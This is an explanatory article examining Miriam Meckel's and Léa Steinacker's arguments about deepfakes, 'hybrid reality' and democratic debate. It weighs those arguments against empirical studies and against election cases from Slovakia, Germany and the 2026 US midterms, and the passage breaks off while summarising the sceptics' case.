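# Miriam Meckel on deepfakes, disinformation and democratic debate

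## Who is Miriam Meckel, and where has she set out her views?

Miriam Meckel is a German communication scholar and journalist who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects public life. She argues that AI can now fabricate pictures, voices and film so convincingly that people are losing a shared sense of what is real. In her view, this harms democratic debate because people who can't tell fact from fiction can call everything into question. She developed much of this argument with her co-author Léa Steinacker, a social scientist who wrote her doctorate on the social effects of AI at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland.

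Miriam Meckel worked as a broadcast journalist and took a doctorate at the University of Münster in 1995. In the 1990s she also wrote books on European television, the structure of television news and how to run a newsroom. After two years as a professor in Münster, she joined the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, where she served from 2001 to 2005. She was first government spokeswoman and a state secretary (a senior official) in the premier's department, and later state secretary for Europe, international affairs and media. Her book *Cyberpolitics and Cyberpolity*, on how political communication was moving online, came out in 2005. She then took a chair at St. Gallen, where she is professor of communication management. In November 2014 the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* appointed her editor-in-chief, the first woman in that post, and in 2017 she became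 its publisher.

Meckel is a media scholar who has also done the jobs she writes about, as both a journalist and a spokesperson. She is not an engineer, and she relies on other people's research to explain how the technology works.

In 2018 Meckel and Steinacker founded ada Learning, which sells training in what it calls future skills, including AI, mainly to companies. Meckel therefore has a commercial interest in AI education, which is relevant when she and Steinacker recommend more of it in their joint work. Their author biographies do name the company, and their most concrete educational demand, that every school should teach about deepfakes, would create more work for teachers than for a firm that trains employees.

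### The vocabulary

Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. The standard example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. A user types an instruction, and a large language model writes an email or an essay by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. In their 2024 book *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere at once"), Meckel and Steinacker call ChatGPT's release the "iPhone moment" of AI, because people with no technical training could suddenly use it.

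Synthetic media are images, sound, video or text made or altered with AI, whether or not anyone means to deceive. They include a birthday greeting from an artificial Hollywood actor, made on a phone and sent to a friend who knows it isn't real.

"Deepfake" is a narrower term, meaning synthetic media that falsely show a real person or event in a believable way. The word joins "deep learning", the AI technique, to "fake", and it began as the alias of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted sex videos with the faces of film stars. Meckel and Steinacker give a political example in *Hybrid Reality* (2021), the paper in which they first made their case. In 2018 the website BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump from the Oval Office. Partway through, the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. Peele supplied the voice, and his production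 team used AI to make Obama's face follow his.

The paper gives most of the credit for such fakes to generative adversarial networks. These are pairs of neural networks that train against each other: one produces an image, the other compares it with genuine material and tries to spot the difference. The producing network adjusts after each failure, and training has worked when its partner can no longer tell the fake from the original. (Many newer image and video generators work on other principles, but the definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on the method.)

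A cheapfake is a deceptive clip made with simple means, such as slowing, cutting or a false caption. In 2020 somebody took footage of a press conference with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed it down and cut out parts of her answers, so that she seemed to slur her words and lose her train of thought. Ordinary editing software is enough to make these changes. The clip first appeared on TikTok.

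Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. Meckel and Steinacker's example of disinformation is a deepfake of Trump in the Oval Office, in which he clears himself of all guilt in his impeachment and announces that the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein did not take his own life in prison. The example is slightly awkward because nobody can tell the maker's intent from the video, and a viewer who believes it and passes it on in good faith is spreading misinformation.

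The categories overlap only partly. The Pelosi clip deceived people without any AI, while the Obama video is a deepfake openly presented as one. In their abstract, Meckel and Steinacker describe deepfakes as one kind of synthetic media, but a few pages later they treat the two terms as synonyms. Because the categories differ, counting AI-made clips doesn't show how many attempts there were to deceive people. Meckel and Steinacker also cite a 2019 count by the firm Deeptrace, which found that more than 90 percent of deepfakes online were pornographic, so even a count of deepfakes would mostly have covered non-political material.

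### The paper, the book and the rest

The paper came first, appearing in English in 2021 in the opening issue of the journal *Morals + Machines*. It is about ten pages long, including pictures and references. In it, Meckel and Steinacker argue that AI fabrication now mixes with human perception into a "hybrid reality", and that this distorts the competition of ideas on which democracies rely. The paper is a conceptual essay, with no experiment or data of their own. They draw on other researchers' studies, news reports and occasionally novelists. It is the best short source for their argument, but it offers little proof that the damage has happened.

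The issue came out about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the paper covers pictures, voices and video, with almost nothing on AI-written text. Meckel and Steinacker already list phone apps that swap faces, but they attribute the really convincing fakes to "a skilled technologist with enough computing power".

Rowohlt, in Hamburg, published *Alles überall auf einmal* on 13 February 2024 as a 400-page hardcover. Its subtitle translates as "How artificial intelligence is changing our world and what we can gain from it". The book is popular non-fiction, with close to thirty pages of endnotes. Meckel and Steinacker say they wrote it to introduce beginners to the subject while also offering something to readers who know the field, and they mix research with what they saw on trips from San Francisco to Shanghai.

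Most of it is not about deepfakes. The table of contents, which the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, has put online together with the prologue, shows how the space divides. There are chapters on the history of AI, economic growth, the labour market, ethics, intelligence and consciousness. The matter that bears on truth and democracy sits mainly in three places:

- Chapter 7, "Deepfakes and disinformation: the end of truth?", runs from page 168 to page 204. Only the chapter on how neural networks achieved their breakthrough is longer, and only by a page.
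- Chapter 8, "(Un)democratic dystopias: what will become of politics?", takes up the next 28 pages.
- Chapter 12, "We hold the strings: approaches to regulating AI", has 22 pages near the end.

Together that is about a quarter of the text. The title of chapter 7 has a question mark, and it's easy to leave it out when quoting the phrase and wrongly suggest that Meckel has declared truth dead.

Chapter 12 describes the state of regulation in the European Union, the United States, China and globally at the end of 2023, according to *Will AI change everything everywhere all at once?*, a review that the digital-industry conference NEXT Conference posted on its website in the month of publication. The chapter's account of the law is therefore about three years old.

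Meckel and Steinacker's *Alles überall auf einmal* (2024), listed on the publisher's foreign-rights page as *Everywhere All at Once*, has sold 30,000 copies, according to Rowohlt, and the Korean publisher Hanbit Biz has bought the rights. The sales figure is undated, and Rowohlt repeats it unchanged for the 2025 paperback, so it may well be out of date and, if so, is presumably too low. The paperback appeared on 17 June 2025 with 416 pages and a new foreword on recent developments in AI. Rowohlt advertises it as a *Spiegel* bestseller, meaning that the hardcover made *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list. The book's inclusion in the bpb's online offering probably widened its audience further, since the agency exists to inform citizens about politics. The bpb text is slightly newer than the first e-book and refers to Google's chatbot as "Gemini, formerly Bard" instead of Bard.

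The English version, Meckel and Steinacker's *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2025), has attracted less attention. It came out for Kindle in July 2025 and had no ratings or reviews on Goodreads at the end of that year. The bookseller's entry for Steinacker and Meckel's *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2025) lists a 354-page paperback, published that October, with Steinacker's name first. As far as book sales can measure it, Meckel's influence is on German-speaking readers.

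The book received friendly press in Germany. The publisher quotes two German reviewers on the English edition. Daniel Haas wrote in the weekly *Die Zeit* on 14 March 2024 that the book "doesn't romanticize or preach", and in February 2024 Vera Linss of the public radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur called it a strong foundation for understanding AI and for taking part in shaping it. Publishers pick favourable lines, so these show little more than that two serious outlets covered the book and liked something in it.

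Hans-Dieter Kübler's *Miriam Meckel, Léa Steinacker* (2024) is a six-page review of their book in *MEDIENwissenschaft*, a quarterly that reviews new work in media studies. It is the longest review in the issue, longer even than one covering three books on AI. Its length doesn't mean it was favourable, but it does show some scholarly interest, since academic journals often ignore popular books.

The friendly reviewers liked Meckel's cheerfulness, which is a little surprising for anyone who knows her mainly from the deepfake argument. Nina Trippel's *Alles überall auf einmal*, a short notice in the Berlin magazine *Cee Cee*, praises the book for looking at opportunities where Germans typically feel angst. The reviewer for NEXT Conference writes that Meckel and Steinacker don't subscribe to any of the current doom theories and treat AI systems as tools. The two would even like to drop the word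 "intelligence" and speak of "data-driven human amplifiers", to keep it clear that people are in control.

The remaining sources are Meckel's columns and interviews, which are short, respond to current news and have no endnotes. They are better evidence of what she thinks at a given moment than a book that went to press months earlier, but the paper and the book are more useful for judging whether she is right, because readers can at least follow their references.

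### Two futures in one prologue

The book's title comes from a film. On a flight to the South by Southwest festival in Texas, Meckel and Steinacker watched *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, in which a laundromat owner discovers that she has countless other lives in parallel universes. The one-sentence summary on the airline's entertainment system was about a Chinese woman who has trouble with her tax return. They wonder whether an AI wrote it or a person who hadn't understood the film, and they see it as an image of how badly people are keeping up with the change around them.

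The parallel universes give them the shape of their outlook, in which good and bad futures are open at the same time. On the hopeful side they ask whether AI could make political systems what they were once supposed to be, representative of everyone's convictions and wishes. They have a mechanism in mind, at least in outline. Generative AI might comb through public discussion, its feelings as well as its facts, and deliver an accurate picture of the state of a society at any moment. Politicians would then know what people want without waiting for the next election or poll. (That last step is implied rather than spelled out.)

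They acknowledge that such a system might lead to a more nuanced conversation, or might start a fight for control over the signals that the AI evaluates. Elsewhere in the prologue they predict a "tsunami" of AI-made content that will churn up online communication, and warn that people will have to build new safe harbours of meaning and understanding so as not to drown in it. That prediction makes the hopeful scenario look less secure than they suggest. A system that gauges public opinion from online posts will also count posts made by other machines, and anyone who can generate a million comments can shift the result. Better representation therefore depends on first solving the problem of fabricated content, or at least on keeping it small.

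The dark side that Meckel and Steinacker describe includes *Demokratiedämmerung*, a twilight of democracy, and the loss of rights and of humanity. They warn that if knowledge about AI stays within a few elite circles, everyone else becomes easy prey. People would no longer know who or what is deciding for them, would lose themselves in distractions and "fake news", and would hand their freedom over to the machines and the companies that run them.

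Meckel and Steinacker say that people will decide which future arrives, and that "We are the ones who can now set important switches" (in translation). They attach no probabilities or dates to either outcome, so almost anything that happens will fit their forecast. The claim works better as a statement about responsibility, but "we" groups together people with different powers and interests. A voter, a newspaper editor, a minister and the head of an AI company can each make different decisions, and some of them gain from choices that harm the others. Meckel and Steinacker partly acknowledge this when they warn of power passing to the operators of the machines.

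## How, in her account, do deepfakes damage a shared sense of what is true?

Meckel gives her fullest answer in her 2021 paper with Steinacker. They argue that AI makes fabrication easier, human psychology makes people receptive, and platforms carry the fakes to a mass audience, so the public ends up unable or unwilling to tell what is true. They support the early steps of this argument much better than the last one.

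### Old forgeries, new networks

They begin with forgeries made without AI. A 1937 photograph of Hitler and his company in the Berlin garden of the film-maker Leni Riefenstahl exists in two versions, and Joseph Goebbels appears in only one. In 2006 Adnan Hajj, a photographer working for Reuters, thickened the smoke over Beirut in his pictures of an Israeli attack. In their view, AI changes the speed, reach and quality of such forgeries.

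They touch on what may be a further difference when they mention media made "completely from scratch". Both older forgeries started from a real photograph, so a sceptic could look for the original and compare. A wholly generated picture has no original, so a sceptic has to show that the event never took place, which is usually harder.

Their explanation of generative adversarial networks (GANs), the technique behind many fakes at the time, is loose. They write that one network learns to analyse images while the other compares the original data with the first one's results. In fact the first network, the generator, doesn't analyse anything. It turns a string of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The second, the discriminator, takes in a picture, which may be a real photograph x or a generated one, and puts out a number D between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the picture is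 real. Training pushes the two networks in opposite directions on one score:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator's settings to raise V and the generator's settings to lower it. V rises as real photographs score closer to 1 and generated ones closer to 0. The generator never receives the real photographs, only a signal about which changes to its output would have raised D. In theory, this process ends when D is ½ for every picture, because the generated pictures then follow the same statistical pattern as the real ones. Meckel and Steinacker add that the networks "improve on their own", but this is true only during training, and people choose the training pictures and decide when to stop.

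Diffusion models have since become the main technique for images and video. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, already listed them beside GANs. Engineers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's written description. If anything, the change of method strengthens the 2021 argument. Meckel and Steinacker still had a skilled technologist in mind, but Maria Pawelec writes in a background paper for the bpb that the generators appearing from 2022 onwards made convincing fakes quick and cheap for many more people to produce.

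### Too much belief or too little?

Meckel and Steinacker attribute people's belief in fakes to the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes people more inclined to believe a statement, even a false one, and to confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits one's existing views. Social media then spread the material to a large public within seconds.

Their main evidence here is a BuzzFeed News analysis of the 2016 American election, which found that false election stories drew more engagement on Facebook than the top election stories of 19 major news outlets combined. From this they infer that sheer repetition seems to have made the false stories believable, "or at the very least shareable".

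The second half of that inference is fine, but the first doesn't follow. Engagement counts things like shares, reactions and comments. A person can share a story to mock it, or comment to say that it's nonsense, and plenty of people pass on headlines without much thought about whether they are true. Nor does a total show how often any one person met the same story, which is what the illusory truth effect depends on. As Schiff and colleagues note, other researchers have found that fake news makes up only a small part of what people read and watch. (The 2016 stories also needed no AI.)

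Meckel and Steinacker fear an end state in which "everything can be called into question", where the problem seems to be doubt rather than credulity. They borrow the technology expert Aviv Ovadya's word "infocalypse" for the point at which genuine and fake information become hard to separate. An overwhelmed public might then fall into "reality apathy", giving up on telling true from false because the effort seems hopeless.

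Repetition makes people believe too much, which is the opposite of reality apathy, where they believe too little or have stopped caring. The paper doesn't explain how a society gets from one to the other. People who have fallen for a few fakes may learn to distrust everything. Or they may doubt selectively, accepting whatever suits their side and calling the rest fake. Confirmation bias alone would produce this selective doubt, without any apathy, and it would damage a shared sense of truth just as badly.

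### What "hybrid reality" adds

Meckel and Steinacker call the resulting condition hybrid reality. They take the adjective from games that mix physical and digital spaces. It comes from biology, where a hybrid is the offspring of two species or breeds. They define hybrid reality broadly as a construct that human perception makes together with physical surroundings, culture and technology.

This seems to describe any period. Social scientists had long held that people construct their picture of reality together, as Meckel and Steinacker themselves say. A newspaper reader in 1900 also built a picture of the world out of perception, culture and technology. If the term only means that machines now take part, it adds little.

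The idea of hybrid reality is more useful if it is read narrowly, as a claim about recordings, which people use to check their interpretations and which anyone can now fake. Two voters who disagree bitterly about what a president's speech meant can usually agree that the president gave it, because both have seen the recording. Older theories of social construction mostly concern how people interpret such a speech. Meckel and Steinacker come close to the narrower reading when they write that people must partly unlearn the habit of treating sound and film as solid evidence of real events.

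But that reading depends on a firmer idea of truth than they seem willing to endorse. They conclude that there has never been a single reality that everybody could believe in, and they approvingly quote Salman Rushdie's remark that truth has always been contested. If reality were entirely a construct, it would be unclear what a deepfake distorts. Their own examples assume a reality that can be distorted. They describe a 2019 video in which Richard Nixon announces that the first Moon landing has failed, and another of Queen Elizabeth II dancing, and comment that of course none of it ever happened. This is ordinary realism about events, and it supports their argument better than the constructivism around it does.

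### Fabricated evidence in the marketplace of ideas

Meckel and Steinacker link a shared sense of reality to democracy through the marketplace of ideas, the theory that truth wins when opinions compete freely. They trace it to the poet John Milton, who in 1644 urged the English Parliament to let people print without a licence because he trusted that truth would win in open debate. John Stuart Mill developed the idea in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a lone dissenter may be right, in which case silencing them deprives everyone else of the chance to correct an error. He also argued that even a false opinion is useful, because people who have to defend a truth understand it better than people who take it for granted.

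Mill was less trusting than this summary suggests, since in the same book he calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. But his case for tolerating error assumes that people can answer a bad argument with reasons and facts, and a forged recording undermines those facts. In Mill's account, people who defend an accepted truth against a wrong opinion understand it more vividly afterwards, but someone who spends a week establishing that a video of a minister is fake learns nothing about the minister.

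Meckel and Steinacker compare the problem to the financial crisis. "Reality derivatives" are now in circulation, they write, and hardly anyone can identify their origins, components or value. Buyers who can't inspect the goods can't reward quality, so competition no longer favors it. Meckel and Steinacker leave open whether the marketplace has failed outright or only needs correcting, as states correct other markets with competition law.

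They cite the economist Ronald Coase for the view that governments should regulate goods and mostly leave ideas alone. But Coase was describing the prevailing opinion, and he went on to argue against it because he saw no fundamental difference between the market for goods and the market for ideas. His own position would have supported their argument better, because they want to treat some deepfakes as a distortion of competition.

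The comparison also has a weakness. Buyers of mortgage bonds couldn't inspect the loans, but they could have refused to buy from sellers with a poor record, and news audiences can avoid sources with a poor record too. Whether fabricated evidence stops the competition from working therefore depends on what people do once they know they can't trust what they see. They might give up on news, or they might move to sources with a reputation to lose.

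### From single fakes to a flood

The prologue to the 2024 book, which the bpb hosts, shifts the emphasis from convincing fakes to the amount of machine-made content. Meckel and Steinacker had already used the image of drowning in 2021, but for a deliberate tactic of drowning true reports in fabricated ones, which they called "whistle-drowning", a term borrowed from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. The book's "tsunami" does not depend on anyone intending to deceive. People may drown in *Gemischtwaren*, the assorted goods of a general store, most of which are presumably harmless individually. The worry is overload, which can affect readers even if they believe nothing false.

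The forecast has held up reasonably well. The German media-education association GMK (2026) describes the release of Google's video generator Veo 3 in mid-2025 as a turning point, when junk video, including deepfakes, flooded the big platforms. Some deepfakes were advertisements with faked endorsements from well-known doctors, and others attributed invented quotations to politicians. DW's *Why AI might kill the internet as we know it* (2026) describes the internet's store of knowledge as already overwhelmed by synthetic trash. Neither source gives counts, so they can't show how much of this material any one person sees. *Echoes of Doubt*, an article on teaching people about generative AI, cites research showing that internet users meet misinformation less often than commonly assumed, although public concern about it is relatively high.

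A larger number of fakes doesn't necessarily make them more persuasive, either. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), Song, Suau and Santos Silva had 801 people in Spain and 800 in Britain each read three false news items about gender, climate change or COVID-19 and rate their trust in them from 1 to 8. Trust varied with the topic and with readers' age, gender and politics, but did not differ significantly between items written by ChatGPT and those written by a person. The experiment dates from June 2023 and covers only text, but it suggests that the early danger of AI writing came more from how cheap it was to produce than from any special power to convince.

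### Do deepfakes make people doubt the news?

Vaccari and Chadwick, two scholars of political communication, had tested part of this before Meckel and Steinacker wrote. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, they warn of a spiral in which fabricated content leads to uncertainty, then distrust, then cynicism. That is very nearly the step missing from the 2021 paper, but Meckel and Steinacker cite Vaccari and Chadwick only for a remark about detection.

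The underlying 2020 experiment used the deepfake of Obama voiced by Jordan Peele. Each of 2,005 people, a sample similar in make-up to the British population, watched one of three versions, chosen at random. Two were deceptive clips that ended with the insult to Trump, and the third was the full video, in which a split screen reveals Peele as the speaker. All participants were then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit".

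| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second deceptive clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second deceptive clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

People who watched the deceptive clips were no more likely to be misled than those who watched the version with an explanation. Some of those who said yes may just have thought it was the kind of thing Obama would say in private. But the deceptive clips left more people unsure, by roughly eight percentage points, and the people who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media.

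Meckel's argument depends on this pattern, but the effect on trust was tiny. Being unsure went with a drop of 0.175 points on a four-step scale, and since the clips made only a few more people unsure, the average loss attributable to the clips was about 0.015 points. No group watched an unrelated video, so Peele's reveal may instead have raised trust while the clips had no effect on it. The question also covered only news on social media. In *New article*, a notice on his website, Chadwick (2020) complained that the *Washington Post* had put a somewhat misleading headline on their summary of the study, and advised readers to ignore the headline.

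A much larger German experiment bears more directly on reality apathy. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected national daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. One group had to identify the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, and the other had to name the countries where real pictures were taken. Readers who took the AI quiz got 28 percent of the answers right, only slightly more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

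Proof that they couldn't tell real from fake did not drive these readers away, which counts against the idea that such proof leads to apathy. Over the next three days they visited the *Süddeutsche*'s pages 2.5 percent more often than the other group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Their concern about disinformation did rise, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news fell. The fall was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 abstract and 0.05 in slides that Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented in July. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself also fell, by about 0.02 points on a scale that ends at 3.

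Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate signals and AI fakery adds some error, Δ, to every outlet. An outlet that checks its material can limit that error to αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Readers then trust it a little less than before, but their trust in its rivals falls further, so demand for it can rise. In Meckel and Steinacker's terms, the marketplace adapts as buyers who can't inspect the goods start paying for the brand.

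The quiz results warrant some caution because 94 percent of the quiz-takers already subscribed to a serious newspaper, and nearly half were 60 or older.

People with a trusted news outlet have somewhere to go when they lose confidence in what they see online. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. If apathy develops, it would more likely start among people with no trusted outlet, but the sample included hardly any of them. The alarm also seems to wear off, as a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern.

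Some evidence supports the idea that mixing human and machine content is itself corrosive. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites work on a "Replicant Effect", which found that people trust AI-written material less in settings where they believe human and machine content are mixed. Such settings are close to what hybrid reality is supposed to mean. But distrusting a text because a machine may have written it is very different from not caring whether it's true.

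### The liar's dividend

Doubt can also benefit liars, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because people know that fakes exist. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Meckel and Steinacker don't use the term in their 2021 paper, but it adds to their line about calling everything into question by identifying who gains from doing so and why.

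The most dramatic case is from Gabon, where the government released a video of the president that critics suspected was a deepfake. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*, soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited the video as part of their motivation. Forensic analysts never found any sign of manipulation. Writing for the bpb, Pawelec cites Donald Trump's false claim in August 2024 that a photograph of a large crowd for Kamala Harris was doctored.

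Cases like these show that people try the tactic, and Schiff and colleagues tested whether it works. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read a report or watched a video about a real political scandal. Some then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In these replies, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what's true any more or blamed political opponents.

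Both replies worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people opposed to the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Against video, the replies failed in three of the four tests. The exception was in November 2022, when the reply blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

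This result is odd for a theory that grew out of worries about deepfakes. The dividend was largest for text, where the natural excuse is "fake news", which doesn't depend on deepfakes. The false denials also didn't generally lower trust in the media. But the video results are four years old. Between the first experiment in February 2021 and the one in November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, and Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false denials may become more effective as awareness grows. Almost everyone has now seen a convincing AI video, so repeating the experiment could well produce different results.

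Evidence from Sudan's civil war suggests prior loyalties matter a great deal. Mohamed (2026) examined the most-liked replies to two posts on X in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed an embarrassing recording of him was AI-made. It was genuine, and 91 percent of 105 commenters rejected his claim. Many argued AI couldn't yet imitate several people talking over each other with inside jokes, while others said they had always known what he was like.

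The other post, from March 2024, carried a fake recording of the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. Again, most of the 106 commenters (82 percent) were distrustful, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave related to AI. More than a third were attacks on the person who posted it. Some commenters believed the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to be saying.

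Popular comments are a poor sample of a population, and Mohamed's labels don't separate distrust of a recording from distrust of the message around it. Even so, very few of the commenters sound apathetic. They were confident and mostly right, though often for reasons that could just as easily have supported a wrong conclusion. This fits selective doubt better than the general exhaustion Meckel and Steinacker describe. Selective doubt would also be harder to correct, because people who judge a recording by whose side it helps care little about proof that it is genuine.

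## What does she fear for elections and journalism, and has it happened?

Meckel says that people already use AI to manipulate politics, and that truth could stop mattering if nobody sets rules. She doesn't predict that a deepfake will decide a particular election, so no single election can prove her right or wrong. But campaigns since 2023 show how far politics has moved in the direction she fears.

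### What she has said, and when

Meckel made her bleakest remarks in an early 2024 interview with *Der Spiegel*, quoted in *Miriam Meckel*, a speakers' agency profile (Schlangenotto, 2024). She said AI could lift civilisation to a new level if people follow certain rules. Otherwise she expects "a dystopia where truth counts for nothing", in which anyone can falsify anything and all that matters is who gets their spin onto the market, and how quickly.

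This forecast depends on whether enough people follow certain rules, which the quoted passage doesn't spell out. If an election passes calmly, one can always say that enough people followed them. In the profile, Meckel also calls herself a thoroughbred optimist and dismisses talk of an imminent end of the world as "bullshit".

Her most recent statement is gentler. On 15 November 2026, twelve days after the US midterm elections, she gave a 25-minute radio interview to Vladimir Balzer, Deutschlandfunk's *Miriam Meckel* (2026). She said that people already use AI for manipulation, but that it could also bind them more closely to democracy and make democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic. She expressed a similar hope in the prologue to her 2024 book with Steinacker.

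Meckel and Steinacker's 2021 paper also describes political cases that had already happened, such as the Pelosi clip. The book presents the "twilight of democracy" only as a possible future.

She is less specific about journalism, which is a little odd for a former editor-in-chief. In the *Spiegel* remarks quoted in the profile, she doesn't mention newsrooms, though a market that rewards the fastest spin is bad for journalists who stop to check facts. In *We must never humanise AI*, an interview with Fischer De Santi for the Swiss retailer Migros, she listed personalised news feeds among the everyday uses of AI that people hardly notice. That example concerns how news reaches readers and doesn't address what will happen to reporters.

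### A recording two days before the vote

The remark about speed is the easiest to compare with a real campaign. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly said it was fake.

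The clip's timing made it hard to answer. To give voters some peace, Slovak law imposes a silence period just before the vote, when the media may not discuss election-related developments. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) reports that the clip went viral anyway and seems to have circulated widely on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Fico said nothing about it, but other prominent politicians shared it. The silence period thus restricted the outlets most likely to check the recording, while private channels continued as usual.

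Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won. *The Times* of London asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes", and other commentators announced a new era of disinformation.

Much of the speculation rested on Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so their figures would already include any votes the recording had changed. A gap between the exit poll and the count therefore suggests a bad poll. De Nadal and Jančárik point to distrustful Fico supporters who wouldn't talk to pollsters, and the director of the polling firm Focus admitted a mistake the day after the election.

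Fico's party finished about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, ahead of Šimečka's. To produce that lead by itself, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's, or keep about 150,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home. That would be a large effect for one recording in two days, though not an impossible one.

De Nadal and Jančárik focus mostly on why Fico's message appealed to so many Slovaks. Websites and social media profiles had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Sixty-nine percent thought that refugees received preferential treatment, and only 18 percent trusted their government. More than half already believed disinformation about rigged elections.

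They conclude that it is hard to imagine better conditions for the deepfake. A suspicious public is more likely to believe a tape about fraud, but many of those most likely to believe it had probably given up on Šimečka long before they heard it. The tape may therefore have changed very few opinions, even if it confirmed what many people already thought.

The recording may still have affected the result. Maria Pawelec writes in her background paper for the bpb that its influence can hardly be determined. The Slovak case is good evidence that a fake can arrive too late for an effective public response, which is consistent with Meckel's remark about speed, but it is weak evidence that a deepfake has decided an election.

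### Invented citizens in the German campaign

*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) provides a count of AI-generated pictures in Germany's federal election of February 2025, which is missing for Slovakia. The researchers examined Instagram posts by the major parties and their youth organisations from the last six weeks of the campaign. They counted the AI-generated pictures, checked whether the parties had labelled them, and recorded what each picture was for.

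The researchers identified 68 synthetic images among more than 1,800 posts, or roughly 4 percent. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) used far more of them than any other party. Most were photorealistic, and many showed "ordinary citizens" or symbolic scenes designed to stir pride, resentment or belonging.

It is less clear how openly the parties did this. Godulla and Hoffmann (2025) write in *Ready or not, here I come*, their editorial for the journal issue that carried the study, that none of the images had a label. In the abstract of the study itself, *A new face of political advertising?*, the researchers say only that the images were often not clearly labelled. The abstract is safer to quote, since one reader might count a vague or hidden label as no label and another might count it as a poor one.

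The 4 percent figure is a share of posts, so a picture that a million people see counts the same as one that nobody sees. The sample covers only official accounts on one platform, so it leaves out anonymous disinformation. The researchers found automated detectors less consistent than trained human coders, but people who judge by eye presumably miss the best fakes, in which case the true figure was higher.

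Most of these pictures probably weren't deepfakes in the strict sense. A picture of an invented pensioner at an invented rally doesn't attribute false words to any real person. Parties have also long hired models to play happy families on posters. Still, a photorealistic picture of an invented citizen can be a small piece of false evidence about who supports a party and how they feel. This comes close to what Meckel and Steinacker call hybrid reality. Fact-checkers have very little to refute because the picture contains no definite claim.

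The same campaign also saw targeted disinformation, which spread mostly on social media and sometimes came from political actors themselves, according to van Berkum's (2025) introduction to an interview with the journalism professor Christina Elmer, *Disinformation as a threat to democratic elections*. The worry returned in September 2026, before the state elections in Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. In the news report *Experten warnen vor Deepfakes im Wahlkampf* (2026), Benjamin Shultz of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation warns of a further loss of trust in politics. He gave this warning before the vote, so it shouldn't count as a finding about what happened.

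### The American midterms of 2026

Political campaigns in the United States have gone much further. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which draws on figures from the journalism institute Poynter, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times that of 2024. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

The multiple sounds more dramatic than it is, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The $187 million figure is more useful because it shows that campaigns take these ads seriously.

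By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some used AI only to generate a street scene in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas.

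Adding these cases together overstates the deception, since an artificial sunset misleads nobody about anything important. The spending and the missing labels don't show how many people changed their minds. They do support Meckel's description of AI as a tool already in use for manipulation, at least for the deepfakes. Nobody has established who made the Slovak recording, whereas much of the American material came from organisations with budgets and lawyers.

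### Why the sceptics aren't alarmed

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, is the best-known argument against alarm. They argue that people who want false political stories could already find more than they had time to read, so making such stories easier to produce has little effect. In their view, better fakes don't help much either, because most people get their news from mainstream sources and would never notice the improvement. They add that tailoring a message to each voter requires good data about that voter and has shown only modest benefits.

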